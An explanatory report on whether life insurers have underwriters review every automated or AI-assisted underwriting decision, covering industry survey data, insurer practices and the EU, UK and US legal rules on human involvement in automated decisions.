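# Human review of every life insurance underwriting decision, and its limits as volume grows

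## How a life insurance application is decided

Life insurance underwriting means judging how likely an applicant is to die while a policy is in force, and deciding whether to insure that person and at what price. An underwriter employed by the insurer places the applicant in a risk class, a group of people with similar expected mortality, and the class sets the price. For a long time the evidence consisted of a questionnaire, a medical exam and doctors' records, and a person read all of it. Insurers now also use software to read files and score applicants, and at some companies the software proposes or issues the decision. Some insurers that use such software still require an underwriter to review every decision before it takes effect. This rule, called universal review, is one of several ways to keep a person in the process.

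### One applicant's path

A 45-year-old woman who takes medication for high blood pressure applies for $500,000 of term life insurance, which pays out only if she dies within a set number of years. Her case is ordinary, since high blood pressure is the medical impairment underwriters see most often, according to the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks.

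The applicant starts with a questionnaire. At the US insurer Principal, it takes about half an hour online, or longer by telephone, and covers her medicines and doses, her doctors, any hospital stays, her income and her foreign travel. The questions are reflexive, meaning that an answer such as "I take blood pressure tablets" opens further questions about it. The insurer then checks her answers against outside records. Principal's *Underwriting guide* lists her driving record, her prescription history, a report from the industry data exchange MIB and, where needed, digital health records.

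Prescription histories come from commercial suppliers. CFPB's *Milliman IntelliScript*, an entry on the US consumer finance regulator's website, describes one that collects records of drug purchases and also sells insurers a risk score. The applicant may ask for her report and dispute what is in it. Regular refills of one blood pressure drug would support her account, while a diabetes drug she never mentioned would contradict it. MIB says that an underwriter who receives information from its report must investigate the applicant's medical history before declining or postponing her application or offering worse terms than she sought.

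Principal next decides whether she needs a medical exam. Applicants aged 41 to 60 can apply for up to $2 million without an exam or laboratory tests. To skip them at 45, she must report blood pressure no higher than 155/90, and her diagnosis must be more than six months old. She also needs a qualifying score from Principal's model; without one, the insurer looks for laboratory results from the past 12 months in her digital records. If she meets the requirements, Principal can issue the policy, sometimes within a day of the interview. Otherwise, it books an exam and underwrites her in the traditional way rather than declining her. It does the same whenever it has to order a statement from her doctor.

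That document, the attending physician's statement, can be a summary of her history or her complete records. NerdWallet's *Behind the Scenes* explains that it gives context an exam cannot, such as the cause of a high reading. For fully underwritten products, John Hancock's *Field underwriting guide* (2025) requires both the statement and an exam from anyone with hypertension. The underwriter wants her current readings and those of the past two years, her medication, her response to it and whether she takes it as prescribed. Other illnesses, such as kidney disease and diabetes, also matter. The underwriter then compares the sources. Corebridge Financial's *Behind the scenes of life insurance underwriting* warns customers that this can stretch the whole process to months.

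The same facts can lead to different classes at different companies. John Hancock may give her its best class if her blood pressure is well controlled. Assurity's *Preferred Plus Guidelines* limits the top class to applicants who aren't being treated for blood pressure, so her tablets rule her out however good her readings are. Assurity's *Tobacco and Non-Tobacco* shows a less demanding class that admits treated applicants with readings up to 140/90. An underwriter who checks a proposed class therefore checks both whether the facts are right and whether the proposal follows this insurer's own guidelines.

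The process ends with an underwriting decision, in which the insurer approves the application at a given risk class, approves it at a higher price, postpones it or declines it. Insurers often express the higher price as a percentage, where 150 percent means they expect about one and a half times the standard mortality. For some conditions, they add a flat charge instead. Principal's guide lists $2.50 per $1,000 of cover as one of its flat charges, which comes to $1,250 a year on a $500,000 policy.

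### Why a wrong decision is costly

The price can stay fixed for decades. The *Underwriting Guide* from SBLI, another US life insurer, lists term policies with guaranteed level premiums for 10 to 30 years. Under a 30-year policy, the applicant would still be paying at 74 the premium the insurer set when she was 45.

An insurer can seldom reopen its decision once it has issued a policy. Under the statute in the New York State Senate's *Individual life insurance policies; standard provisions as to contractual rights and responsibilities*, a policy must become incontestable once it has been in force for two years during the insured's life. The exceptions are narrow, chiefly unpaid premiums and conditions on military service. If the applicant misstated her age, the insurer adjusts the benefit to what her premium would have bought at the correct age. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's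 *Standard Policy Provisions and Optional Riders* describes much the same rule for that state. Even within the two years, an insurer normally needs a false or missing answer in the application to contest a policy, so it normally can't do so just because it, or its model, misread a truthful applicant's file.

The size of the loss depends on the kind of mistake. The Society of Actuaries' *Validating Algorithmic Underwriting Models* (2020), a report on a panel of insurers, reinsurers, consultants and regulators, draws on a 2018 industry survey of accelerated programs. Applicants whom full underwriting would have declined had an implied mortality six times that of the class they were given. One panelist put the figure at twice for people who should have paid a higher price but were charged a normal one. If a class has, for illustration, two deaths per 1,000 people a year, a $500,000 policy costs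 the insurer $1,000 a year in expected claims. At six times the mortality it costs $6,000, and the premium does not change. Because few people die in the early years of a policy, a model can make this mistake for a long time before the insurer sees it in the claims.

If an insurer overestimates an applicant's risk, she may overpay for as long as she keeps the policy, or go without cover. The error can also affect her applications to other companies. Principal, for example, does not offer its no-exam route to anyone whom an insurer has previously declined or charged extra.

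### What the software hands to the underwriter

Three kinds of tool are in use. *AI-Powered Underwriting* (Craven, Fariss and Niemerg, 2026), a conference presentation from the insurer Primerica and the consulting firm Milliman, gives an example of each.

Fixed rules, which the trade calls expert systems, are chains of if-then statements written by people. Principal's blood pressure limit is one example. The rules give the underwriter a definite result, such as "eligible", "order an exam" or "send to an underwriter", and anyone can look up which rule produced it.

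Predictive scores come from machine-learning models fitted to past data, usually tables of information such as prescriptions and diagnosis codes. The underwriter receives a number for expected mortality or illness. The same inputs always produce the same number, which makes a score easy to test, but the underwriter cannot tell from the number alone which part of the file led to it.

Language models are typically used to condense a physician's statement, often long and disorderly, into a short summary. Underwriters are in a weaker position with a summary than with a rule or a score, because a summary that leaves something out looks just like a complete one. The output can also vary when the input does not. At a conference session covered for the trade press in *AI and life insurance* (Hilton, 2026), panelists described tests in which small or irrelevant changes to the input altered the model's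 decision. Craven and colleagues make the fair point that human underwriters are inconsistent too. Niemerg, who directs data science at Milliman's underwriting-data business, raised the practical difficulty by asking "how much automation did you really create?" if underwriters must go back and check each fact in a summary.

Most real systems combine language models, predictive models and rules. A language model can turn a doctor's notes into a table, a predictive model can compute a score from the table, and a rule can act on the score. Craven and colleagues also describe assistants that recommend a risk class and give a rationale, so the underwriter starts from a finished answer instead of the evidence.

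US regulators have a vocabulary for this difference. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, supported a 2023 survey that asked life insurers how far their models influence decisions. NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* defines three levels:

- Automation: the model runs without anyone having to step in.
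- Augmentation: the model proposes an answer, but a person decides.
- Support: the model supplies facts or analysis only, with no proposal about what to decide or do.

For the 45-year-old, a summary of her doctor's notes is support, a message proposing the second-best class is augmentation, and a system that issues her policy at that class without an underwriter's involvement is automation. The level depends more on how the insurer uses a tool than on the kind of tool. A score that only informs the underwriter is support, but if company guidelines tie every score above some value to a particular class, the score is in effect a suggestion, which makes it augmentation.

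### Accelerated and automatic decisions

Accelerated underwriting means deciding on an application without a medical exam or fluid tests when other data suffice. NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting*, a background page for the public, compares a traditional process that takes weeks or months with an accelerated one that takes hours, and notes that some applicants must go back to the full process because the available data are too limited. The term refers to the evidence the insurer collects, so a person may still make the decision. Straight-through processing means issuing a decision with no human involvement in the individual case.

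An insurer can skip the medical exam and still have an underwriter decide the application. In SBLI's accelerated process, which requires no exam, an underwriter at the home office assesses the MIB, driving and prescription records together with a score based on public data. SBLI lists treated high blood pressure as an accepted condition, and $500,000 is within its limits for the applicant's age, so she could get a fast decision from a person. However, the term "accelerated" is not always used in the same way. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Group Defines 'Accelerated Underwriting' Over Industry Protests* reports that a tentative definition for insurers' reports to regulators depended on the use of predictive modeling. If a company says it "accelerates" half its applications, that doesn't show how many of them an underwriter saw.

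The closest official wording for straight-through processing is in the survey report, where NAIC defines automated approval and automated denial as decisions made "without human intervention on that particular application". People wrote the rules, trained the model and chose the threshold, but none of them reviewed the individual application. The threshold is the score, confidence level, age or sum insured at which a case passes from automatic decision to human review.

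### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

Hilton describes insurers as taking a "human-in-the-loop" approach, in which AI makes recommendations and underwriters keep final authority. People use the phrase for at least four arrangements, which protect against different mistakes. Suppose an applicant's records contain a note of early kidney disease, the language model's summary omits it, and the system proposes the best class on offer.

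| Arrangement | Which cases a person examines | When | The missed kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal review | Every case | Before the decision takes effect | An underwriter has a chance to find it |
| Review of adverse decisions only | Declines, postponements and worse offers | Before the decision takes effect | Nobody looks, because the proposal is favorable |
| Review of referred cases | Cases that trigger a rule or threshold | Before the decision takes effect | Somebody looks only if another feature of the file triggers a referral |
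| Sampling after issue | A selection of issued policies | After the policy is in force | Somebody finds it only if the sample includes her policy |

Only the arrangement in the top row is universal review. It follows the NAIC's definition of a model that feeds into a "non-automated" decision. The system cannot approve or deny the application by itself, a human decision-maker has both the ability and the responsibility to decide independently of it, and the insurer has protocols to ensure that each recommendation is "actively reviewed and not adopted by default". The NAIC defines this separately for approvals and denials, and an insurer has to meet both definitions before it can say that it reviews everything. An underwriter who just clicks "accept" on a list of proposals does not meet this standard, despite having handled every case. One of the Society of Actuaries' panelists suggested treating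 the model as "a junior underwriter" whose suggestions need constant oversight.

Reviewing only adverse decisions protects applicants from wrongful refusal but leaves the insurer exposed to its most expensive mistake, approving someone it should have declined. The protection for applicants also depends on what the insurer counts as adverse. An applicant who sought the best rate class and was offered the next one has received worse terms than she asked for, but if the insurer sends only declines to an underwriter, no underwriter will see her file.

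Referral sends underwriters the applications that the rules flag as likely to have problems. Hilton describes the same kind of triage, in which simple applications move quickly and complex ones go to underwriters. This approach can miss applications that look simple but aren't. Another of the Society's panelists remarked that algorithms "never get suspicious", and once agents or applicants learn which hazard a system overlooks, they can exploit the gap repeatedly.

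Insurers use sampling mainly to measure the underwriting process. In a post-issue audit, the insurer obtains more information on a policy it has already issued and checks whether that information would have changed the decision. The Society's panel recommended pairing audits with random holdouts, in which the insurer fully underwrites a random share of the applications that qualified to skip the exam. A holdout takes place before issue, so it can correct decisions on the applications in its sample. For all other applicants, both methods provide an error rate, which the insurer can use to repair the model or adjust its prices.

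Insurers can combine these arrangements, for instance by auditing a sample of policies that an underwriter has already reviewed. Craven and colleagues expect underwriters to handle fewer cases and spend more time managing the overall process. This would mean less universal review and more reliance on referral and sampling.

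## Which insurers review every decision, and their reasons

Few life insurers disclose whether an underwriter reviews every decision. The most detailed answers come from the 2023 survey for which NAIC defined its three levels of model influence. Fourteen states ran the survey and selected 179 companies, mostly for their size. Of these, 76 used AI or machine learning somewhere in their life insurance business, and 18 more planned to use it or were exploring it. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company complied with the law, and NAIC published them without company names. Companies therefore had less reason to exaggerate, although they were still writing to their regulators.

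### What insurers told the states in 2023

Insurers answered an open-ended question about how much human intervention went into decisions based on model results. NAIC printed 41 answers about pricing and underwriting. Any count of them is rough, because several are near-duplicates, probably from companies in the same group, and others are too vague to classify ("human can override").

Nine answers describe a person deciding or reviewing every case. One reads, "All underwriting decisions are currently reviewed by a human underwriter." At another company, underwriters take part in every application and are responsible for the final decision. Other companies treat the model's output as supporting information or "directional guidance".

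About fifteen answers describe human review of only some cases. Typically the model issues policies in clear cases and refers marginal ones to an underwriter, who can depart from its suggestion. In four of these answers, refusals are left to people. Only one company stated outright that its software can deny applications as well as approve them. The amount of automation varies even within a company, and one insurer reported a range from under 10 percent to over 40 percent across its programs.

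No company described underwriting without any human involvement. One came close, saying its more automated models may involve people only in monitoring trends, handling appeals and setting thresholds. In that case, an applicant who did not appeal would get a decision that no underwriter had reviewed. Companies also used "human involvement" loosely. One insurer, answering a question about risk management, reported 100 percent human involvement because its model only informs decisions, but also reported that 22 percent of cases went straight through.

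Only one company that reviews every decision said it may stop. Its experts now check every risk class its model assigns, but it may use the model "in a fully automated way in the future". It already leaves software largely to decide whether an applicant must give an expanded blood sample, so its review covers every final risk class but not every earlier step. The word "currently" in the plainest answer suggests that a second company may have similar plans, but the survey offers no other evidence of this.

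Companies also listed their models and marked how much each one influences decisions. In the table below, the second column counts companies. The others count models, and a company could list more than one.

| Use of the models | Companies using, planning or exploring | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated approval or denial | 35 of 49 | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
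| Input to a non-automated approval or denial | 27 of 50 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Assigning the risk class | 33 of 50 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |

By mid-2023, 29 companies were using AI to approve or deny applications automatically, so human review of every decision was probably a minority practice among insurers that used AI to underwrite. The counts don't measure how many applicants got a decision without human review, because a model marked "automation" might handle a tenth of a company's applications or nearly half. They also combine approvals with denials. Eleven models marked "automation" provided input to decisions that people made, since a model can run unattended and still send its result to an underwriter.

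The survey's definition of AI also excluded scorecards that use a fixed formula to turn an applicant's characteristics into a decision. An insurer could therefore use such a scorecard to issue policies automatically and still truthfully report that no AI model made decisions on its own.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) gives a better idea of how many applications reach an underwriter. Gen Re is a reinsurer, which means it takes on part of the risk of other insurers' policies in return for part of the premium. The survey covered 30 US life insurers. Of the applications they processed in 2024, about 12 percent were eligible for a fully automated decision, 47 percent were eligible for an accelerated route that still includes an underwriter's review, and 41 percent went through traditional underwriting.

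By those figures, an underwriter was involved in at least 88 percent of applications. The average does not show how many of the 30 companies review every application, because one company that automates nothing and another that automates 24 percent would also average 12 percent. But the trend is toward automation. About two-thirds of the companies had made material changes to their programs in the previous 12 months, and new fully automated processes were among the most common changes.

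Two polls are consistent with this partial adoption. In February 2026, Pacific Life surveyed 103 senior underwriting executives at its own symposium. A fifth said their firms had built AI into daily work, 24 percent regularly used it to support decisions, and 38 percent were still running pilots. *Inside the Study* (Mohammed, Rengachary and Chittal, 2026) analyzes more than 400 written responses from a session at an underwriters' conference. Respondents broadly expected software to take over routine cases and people to handle the exceptions, but they had not settled where human judgment should remain. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon-Affat, 2026) reports from a Society of Actuaries panel that the value of AI so far is "uneven, case-specific" and depends heavily on an insurer's data and workflow.

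Manulife, a large Canadian insurer, gave up universal review. Karen Cutler, its chief underwriter for Canada, told Hemmadi (2026) in *Manulife now uses AI to say yes to life insurance applications* that underwriters reviewed every application before 2018. A model now screens applications first and automatically approves about 58 percent of the eligible ones. According to Manulife's *Risky business*, quick approval is limited to its healthiest clients applying for smaller amounts, and an application goes to an underwriter if, for instance, the client cannot say why a doctor prescribed a drug. The 58 percent is therefore not comparable with Gen Re's 12 percent, which is a share of all applications.

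Manulife's model can approve applicants but cannot decline anyone or offer a higher price because of health, Cutler explained in *Where AI is (and isn't) in life insurance underwriting right now* (Urosevic, 2026). Manulife therefore kept human review of adverse decisions when it stopped having people review every decision.

Automation goes further in some other markets. The British insurer Legal & General (2026) processes over 80 percent of applications straight through and employs 180 underwriters in the UK. It also writes to every customer to confirm their details before cover starts, so the applicant does some of the checking that an underwriter might otherwise do. Health & Protection, a UK trade publication, reported an industry analysis with similar straight-through rates of 85 percent for life cover and 80 percent for critical illness cover. In China, Ping An underwrote 94 percent of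 its life insurance policies within seconds in 2025, according to its *Technology Enablement as a Core Engine of Service Innovation*, which is too fast for a person to have read a medical file. That figure covers only policies, so it leaves out the applications that Ping An refused.

Insurers that let software refuse applicants are harder to identify. Besides the unnamed company in the 2023 survey, the clearest case is simplified-issue policies, which ask few health questions. Gen Re's survey excluded these policies, and its definition of them includes an automatic decision to approve or decline. Group insurance is also highly automated, but the published figure covers only approvals. Insurance Business' *Automation surges in US group medical underwriting* reports that 81 percent of companies in another Gen Re survey had systems that could approve cover without an underwriter.

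### The reasons for reviewing every decision

Insurers in the 2023 survey described their practice but seldom gave reasons for it. The arguments for reviewing every decision come mainly from reinsurers and executives, and from what such review allows insurers to do.

Accountability is perhaps the simplest reason. If an underwriter approves each decision, someone can explain it to the applicant and answer for it. Mohammed and colleagues found that the industry does not yet know who is accountable when a model fails, and universal review avoids the problem by leaving responsibility where it was before. But an insurer can assign responsibility without reviewing each file. One company told the states that it names the people who own each high-impact model and its controls, including models that run with little or no human intervention. Those people can fix the model, whereas a reviewer can only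 correct one application at a time. A reviewer without time to check a file may also take the blame for an error she had little chance of finding.

A second argument for human review is that AI output can be unreliable. Gen Re's *AI in Life & Health Underwriting* argues that AI tools should assist with underwriting decisions and not make them independently, because the technology has so far "not been entirely reliable". Errors can arise before any model assesses the risk. Software that turns scanned pages into text may misread a laboratory value, and a language model may then put the wrong value into a fluent summary. With a person checking, an insurer can use tools that are too inaccurate to work alone. Milliman's Niemerg said at the session Hilton covered that 90 percent accuracy can be very useful if people validate the output.

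Models that learn from past decisions can also reproduce outdated standards. Gen Re's example is diabetes in Asian markets. Over the past decade, insurers there have moved from uniformly strict terms to terms that depend on the applicant's age at onset, how long they have had the disease and how well it is controlled. A model trained on older files may keep proposing surcharges or refusals that the insurer no longer wants, and it will do so for every similar applicant. An underwriter who knows the current guidelines can catch these errors.

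The reliability argument is strongest for language models, but in 2023 insurers listed no neural networks, the technology behind language models, among the models they used for automated approval or denial. They mostly used regressions and ensembles, which combine several simpler models. These also make mistakes but are easier to test than language models. An insurer can also correct for outdated training data directly, for example by giving recent decisions more weight, as Gen Re suggests. That fixes the problem for every applicant, so reviewers don't have to catch it in each file.

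Reviewing every decision also gives the insurer data for later automation. For each application, the insurer has both the model's proposal and the underwriter's decision, so it can see where the two agree. If underwriters saw only referred cases, the insurer couldn't make this comparison for the rest. Manulife was able to train its model on its underwriters' past decisions because they had once reviewed every application.

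This reason no longer applies once the insurer has enough data, which a sample may provide. Suppose underwriters disagree with a model on 5 percent of cases. To measure that rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, the insurer needs about 1,800 randomly chosen files. The companies in Gen Re's survey received an average of 108,510 applications in 2024, so this would be less than 2 percent of a year's applications. The insurer would need larger samples for rare diseases. One company in the 2023 survey had underwriters score over 1,000 cases a month and used the results to recalibrate.

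Showing underwriters the proposal before they decide can also make the data less reliable. An underwriter may lean toward the proposal, and the records will then overstate how often she would have reached the same answer alone. A smaller set of decisions made without seeing the proposal could be more useful than a complete set from underwriters who saw it first.

There is little evidence that reinsurers keep universal review in place. They could make human review a condition of their terms, and they have an interest in how an insurer underwrites because they pay part of the claims when it accepts someone it should have refused. But none of the companies mentions reinsurers in its answers about human intervention, and reinsurers seem to want to influence automation more than to prevent it. Some insurers in Gen Re's survey consult them to keep the extra mortality from faster underwriting within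 expectations. Manulife reports that its reinsurers reviewed and supported the new application process that feeds its model, and Gen Re itself advises on how to design straight-through processing.

Insurers also worry about customers' trust. One company that had no plans to use AI told the states that life insurance requires people to respond to the insured's needs, and that a canned response does not show empathy. Cutler made a more practical argument, saying that Manulife does not expect a model to "turn over every rock" to find a way to approve a difficult case. An underwriter might ask for one more test result, or notice that an alarming entry in the records has a harmless explanation. This is a good reason to have people review adverse decisions, but a much weaker one for delaying an approval at the price the applicant wanted. In Pacific Life's survey, which reflects the views of executives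 rather than customers, 57 percent thought that younger customers' demand for faster, digital service would be the main generational influence on the industry over the next decade.

The last common reason is caution about regulators, and the 2023 survey gives it some support. Among companies that did not use AI, 21 said they were waiting for regulatory guidance, although 48 saw no compelling business reason to use it. In its report, the NAIC calls decision systems that run without human intervention or oversight "an important regulatory concern". An insurer that keeps underwriters in every decision can expect fewer questions on that point, and it can automate once the rules are clear. Reversing automation after a regulator objects would be harder, because the insurer might no longer have enough underwriters.

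But a model is still subject to the rules when underwriters review every decision. According to Gen Re, the European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it materially influences life underwriting decisions, and a model can do that even when a person makes the final choice. And if the model rates one group of applicants too harshly and underwriters usually accept its suggestions, the insurer will treat that group unfairly despite the review.

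### The case for straight-through processing

Speed is the most common reason for changing the process. In Gen Re's survey, 52 percent of companies listed issuing policies faster among their top three goals, while 34 percent listed reducing underwriters' workload and 17 percent listed consistent decisions. Manulife's model approves its simplest cases within minutes. Faster decisions may also increase sales, because applicants have less time to change their minds. The share of approved applications that became policies was 86 percent for the automated route, 78 percent for the accelerated route and 63 percent for the traditional route.

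Removing the underwriter accounts for only part of these gains. Accelerated cases took an average of 9 days to reach a decision, compared with 28 for traditional ones, even though most accelerated cases still went to an underwriter. Much of the time saved therefore comes from skipping the medical exam and other slow evidence. Removing the underwriter probably explains only part of the gain in sales, too. The gap between the automated and accelerated routes is 8 points, about half the gap between the accelerated and traditional ones. Some of it must reflect differences between applicants, because healthy people with simple files are more likely to qualify for automation and to get the price they hoped for.

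Concern about staffing is another argument for automating simple cases. In Pacific Life's survey, 70 percent of executives were concerned about the long-term supply of underwriters, and the largest group of respondents blamed an aging workforce and the loss of its knowledge. If software takes the simple cases, the remaining staff can spend their time on the difficult ones. The time saved can be modest, though. According to Celent's *Manulife Automated Underwriting Decision Engine (MAUDE)* (2026), Manulife's model does the work of six full-time underwriters. New underwriters also learn from simple cases, so automating those cases could worsen the shortage in the long run.

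Manulife sets its prices to allow for applicants whom the model wrongly approves, and Cutler told Hemmadi that its human underwriters "are not expected to be 100 per cent perfect either". This reasoning is sound up to a point, because the fair comparison is between the error rate of the model alone and that of the model and an underwriter together, with the underwriter's cost taken into account.

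Whether review is worth that cost depends on how often it prevents a serious mistake. In the earlier illustration, approving an applicant whom the insurer should have declined added $5,000 a year to its expected claims. Suppose an underwriter's review would prevent one such mistake in every 200 automatic approvals. It would save the insurer an average of $25 a year per policy, or $500 over 20 years if those figures held, ignoring interest and cancelled policies. A review costing less than $500 would then be worthwhile. If review prevented only one mistake in 2,000, it would save $50 per policy over the same period, which might not cover the underwriter's time.

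An insurer can tell which of these cases applies only by having people review some of the applications its model would approve. At Manulife, underwriters, data scientists, and pricing and risk specialists audit each new model's decisions for a period after launch. The company also continues to compare those decisions with the ones it would expect from its underwriters.

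## What the law requires of human involvement

None of the main rules in the EU, the UK, Quebec, the US or Singapore requires a life insurer to have a person review every underwriting decision. In the EU and the UK, the special rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Otherwise, the insurer needs a legal ground for automating, which is harder to find when the decision uses health data, and must usually let the applicant bring in a person afterwards. Quebec requires only that the applicant be able to bring in a person afterwards. US insurance regulators focus on how insurers govern and test their models.

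### EU data protection law and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition, which binds companies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

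Life insurers face a further condition because they use health data. Even under an exception, an automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An insurer that wants software alone to decide on the 45-year-old with high blood pressure therefore needs her explicit consent, unless national law provides a public-interest ground. The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, which is easier to show if she could have had an underwriter decide instead.

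The SCHUFA judgment made it less certain that an insurer can avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an underwriter at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

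The German court handling the loan applicant's case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". On those facts, the CJEU held that the score played a "determining role", so calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the agency could have said that it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

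The closest parallel in life insurance is a risk score bought from an outside supplier, such as one based on prescription records. If underwriters decline nearly everyone whose score falls below some value, a court could treat the supplier's scoring as the automated decision, even though an underwriter signed each refusal. The law is less clear for a model that the insurer built itself. The Court was concerned about a gap between two companies, which does not arise when one company both produces the score and makes the final decision. A court would then have to examine more directly whether the underwriter's review was real.

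### The reviewer who nearly always agrees

The Court did not set a rate of agreement with the score above which a human review stops counting. Before the judgment, a lender might have relied on having a human reviewer even if that person usually followed the score, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that this position "may no longer be tenable". PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* warns against using a score as a knock-out criterion. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 has to show that it assessed the whole case and that the score only supported the assessment.

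A high rate of agreement can mean that the underwriter is passive, but it can also mean that the model is good and most cases are easy. The overall rate can also hide how often proposed declines become final, which is what mattered in SCHUFA. Suppose a model proposes 950 approvals and 50 declines, and underwriters change 40 of the approvals and none of the declines. They have agreed with the model 96 percent of the time, which doesn't look extreme, but they accepted every proposed decline. An insurer that wants to know its legal exposure should therefore measure agreement separately for adverse decisions.

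An insurer should find out why its underwriters agree with the model. An underwriter who reads the medical evidence, applies the company's guidelines and reaches the same answer as the model may not have relied on it, whereas one who checks only that the score belongs to the right applicant has relied on it completely. Mike's *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (2026), a review of decisions by European courts and data protection authorities, similarly treats human review as inadequate when the reviewer rubber-stamps results without criteria for interpreting them or authority to depart from them.

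Authorities have found it easier to act when no human took part in the decision. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from 2025 in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute. The data protection authority reconstructed the process, found that no human had taken part and held that the credit agency's score had been a decisive criterion. In a case involving an underwriter, an authority would need stronger evidence about what she did.

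Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since made it easier for applicants to prove that a score caused a refusal. On 21 October 2026 it ruled in four disputes over access to information about SCHUFA scores. A court in Dresden must now rehear the cases, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). If a company refuses a contract soon after receiving a score, courts will presume that the score was the cause, so the applicant doesn't need the company's internal papers to prove it, according to Hubrig's commentary on the rulings, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). But a person can demand details of how the score is calculated only after suffering a concrete disadvantage. Hubrig criticizes this limit because it rules out scrutiny in advance.

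The rulings concern credit, and a court might treat underwriting differently. If the court applied the same presumption, an insurer that declined an applicant soon after buying a score would need evidence that its underwriter had considered more than the score, and a fast decision would help the applicant's case.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed restructuring it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law, but an early compromise text among the member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026).

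### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It lists AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. An insurer cannot avoid this classification by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human review at the end of the process does not change.

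A narrow exemption covers systems that perform a minor procedural or preparatory task, and the type of human involvement can help show that a task is minor. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they evaluate personal aspects such as health. A language model that only sorts incoming documents might qualify, but one that summarizes a medical file probably wouldn't if the decision depends on the summary. Insurers also can't qualify by splitting a system into parts that each look minor. If a language model, a predictive score and a rule work in sequence to propose a class, the European Commission would assess them as a single system.

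The draft covers software that reviews life insurance applications, including for policies that repay a loan on death. It doesn't cover software that handles complaints about an insurer's decisions, or product design that doesn't assess individuals. Insurers have disputed how much of their older mathematics the high-risk list also covers more than whether life underwriting belongs on it. Hadjistyllis (2026) warns in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, that undefined terms could extend the list to standard actuarial techniques.

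Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the insurer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

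Article 14 supports the view that insurers must be able to override any decision but need not review every one. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it generally requires two people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. It sets no such rule for insurance, and instead requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An insurer could therefore let software issue low-risk policies while trained staff monitor the results and intervene, although a regulator could still find this too little oversight for decisions with worse consequences.

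These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. For life underwriting systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission says that systems financial institutions put into service before that date need not comply unless their design later changes significantly. An insurer could therefore run an older underwriting model for years without meeting Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions.

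### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026), replaced a general prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. A company that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

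Life insurers gain less from this reform than most companies do, because the Act keeps tighter limits on automated decisions based even partly on health data. An insurer can make such a decision only if the applicant explicitly consents, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorized by law. The Data Protection Act 2018 contains a public-interest condition for insurance that covers health data used in underwriting. This gives UK insurers a plausible way to automate without consent if they can show that automation is necessary for the contract.

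The rules also cover favourable decisions. The definition of a significant decision that applies to insurers is not limited to adverse effects, unlike the one in the part of the Act on law enforcement. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the "provision or denial of insurance" among the effects to consider. An insurer that automates approvals and leaves refusals to people, as Manulife does in Canada, would still be taking automated decisions under UK law whenever its software approved someone.

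What makes involvement meaningful is the subject of draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It lists five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
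- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

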